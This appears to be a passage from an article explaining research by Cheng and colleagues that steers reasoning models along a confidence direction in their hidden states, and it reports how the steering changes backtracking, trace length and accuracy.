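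Cheng and colleagues built the commitment direction to change the next word, but the confidence direction changed it about as much. The commitment direction barely changed the rating. The two directions are nearly perpendicular. These results suggest that lower confidence leads to "wait", and that the model can also write "wait" or stop for reasons that don't affect its confidence.

Ratings tend to rise over a trace, so the confidence direction might only encode how far along the trace is. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from proposals rated high and low at matching positions, and it kept 89% of its effect on the next word. They did not compare it with random pushes of the same size, which matters because the strongest pushes were as long as the average hidden state. But pushing along the commitment direction did not change the rating, so not every large push does.

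When "wait" became less likely, the model usually kept reasoning without it, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. At proposals where the model had been about to backtrack, the strongest push towards confidence cut the probability of a reflection word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. Adding a confident sentence to the text, such as one declaring the answer final, raised the share of traces that ended by more (16 to 44 points) but changed the probability of a reflection word much less.

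In the longer test, the researchers kept steering the model at every token after a proposal and let it finish. The results below for length and proposals cover only proposals in the middle of a trace, while the change in accuracy also covers final proposals.

| Model | Push | Tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Towards confidence | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
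| Olmo 3 32B | Away from confidence | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Towards confidence | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Away from confidence | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Towards confidence | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Away from confidence | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

Pushing away from confidence made the models write about 2,500 more tokens on average and propose their answers several more times, but accuracy did not improve. On a chemistry question, Qwen3 normally concluded that the answer was D and stopped. With the push, it went back to an earlier step and considered whether the product was a different compound. Pushing towards confidence removed checks and did little harm. This fits the formula for the value of a check, because the models corrected fewer wrong answers but also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the contested questions,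 Olmo's corrections fell from 16% to 11%, and its changes from right to wrong fell from 7% to 4%.

The table lists the push strengths that worked best in a search, and stronger pushes can make a model much less accurate. Doubling the push away from confidence lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 41 points.

Confidence may do more harm early in a trace than later. When the researchers applied a weak push from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The largest single drop, for Olmo on AIME (80.8% to 75.8%), could be due to chance, but it fits their explanation that overconfidence hurts most in the steps that set up the solution. When the push began only after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and traces were 3% to 10% shorter.

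Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that controlling backtracking with a push doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the same signal, so they also measured how far each proposal's hidden state lies along the confidence direction without any push. For Olmo and Qwen3, this position predicted whether the model would stop, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. For the distilled Qwen, the correlation was zero, even though the position did predict the probability of a reflection word. Only the other two models went through reinforcement learning, and the researchers suggest that this training may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Some traces also end with little confidence, when the model writes that it has spent a long time and goes with the answer it has.
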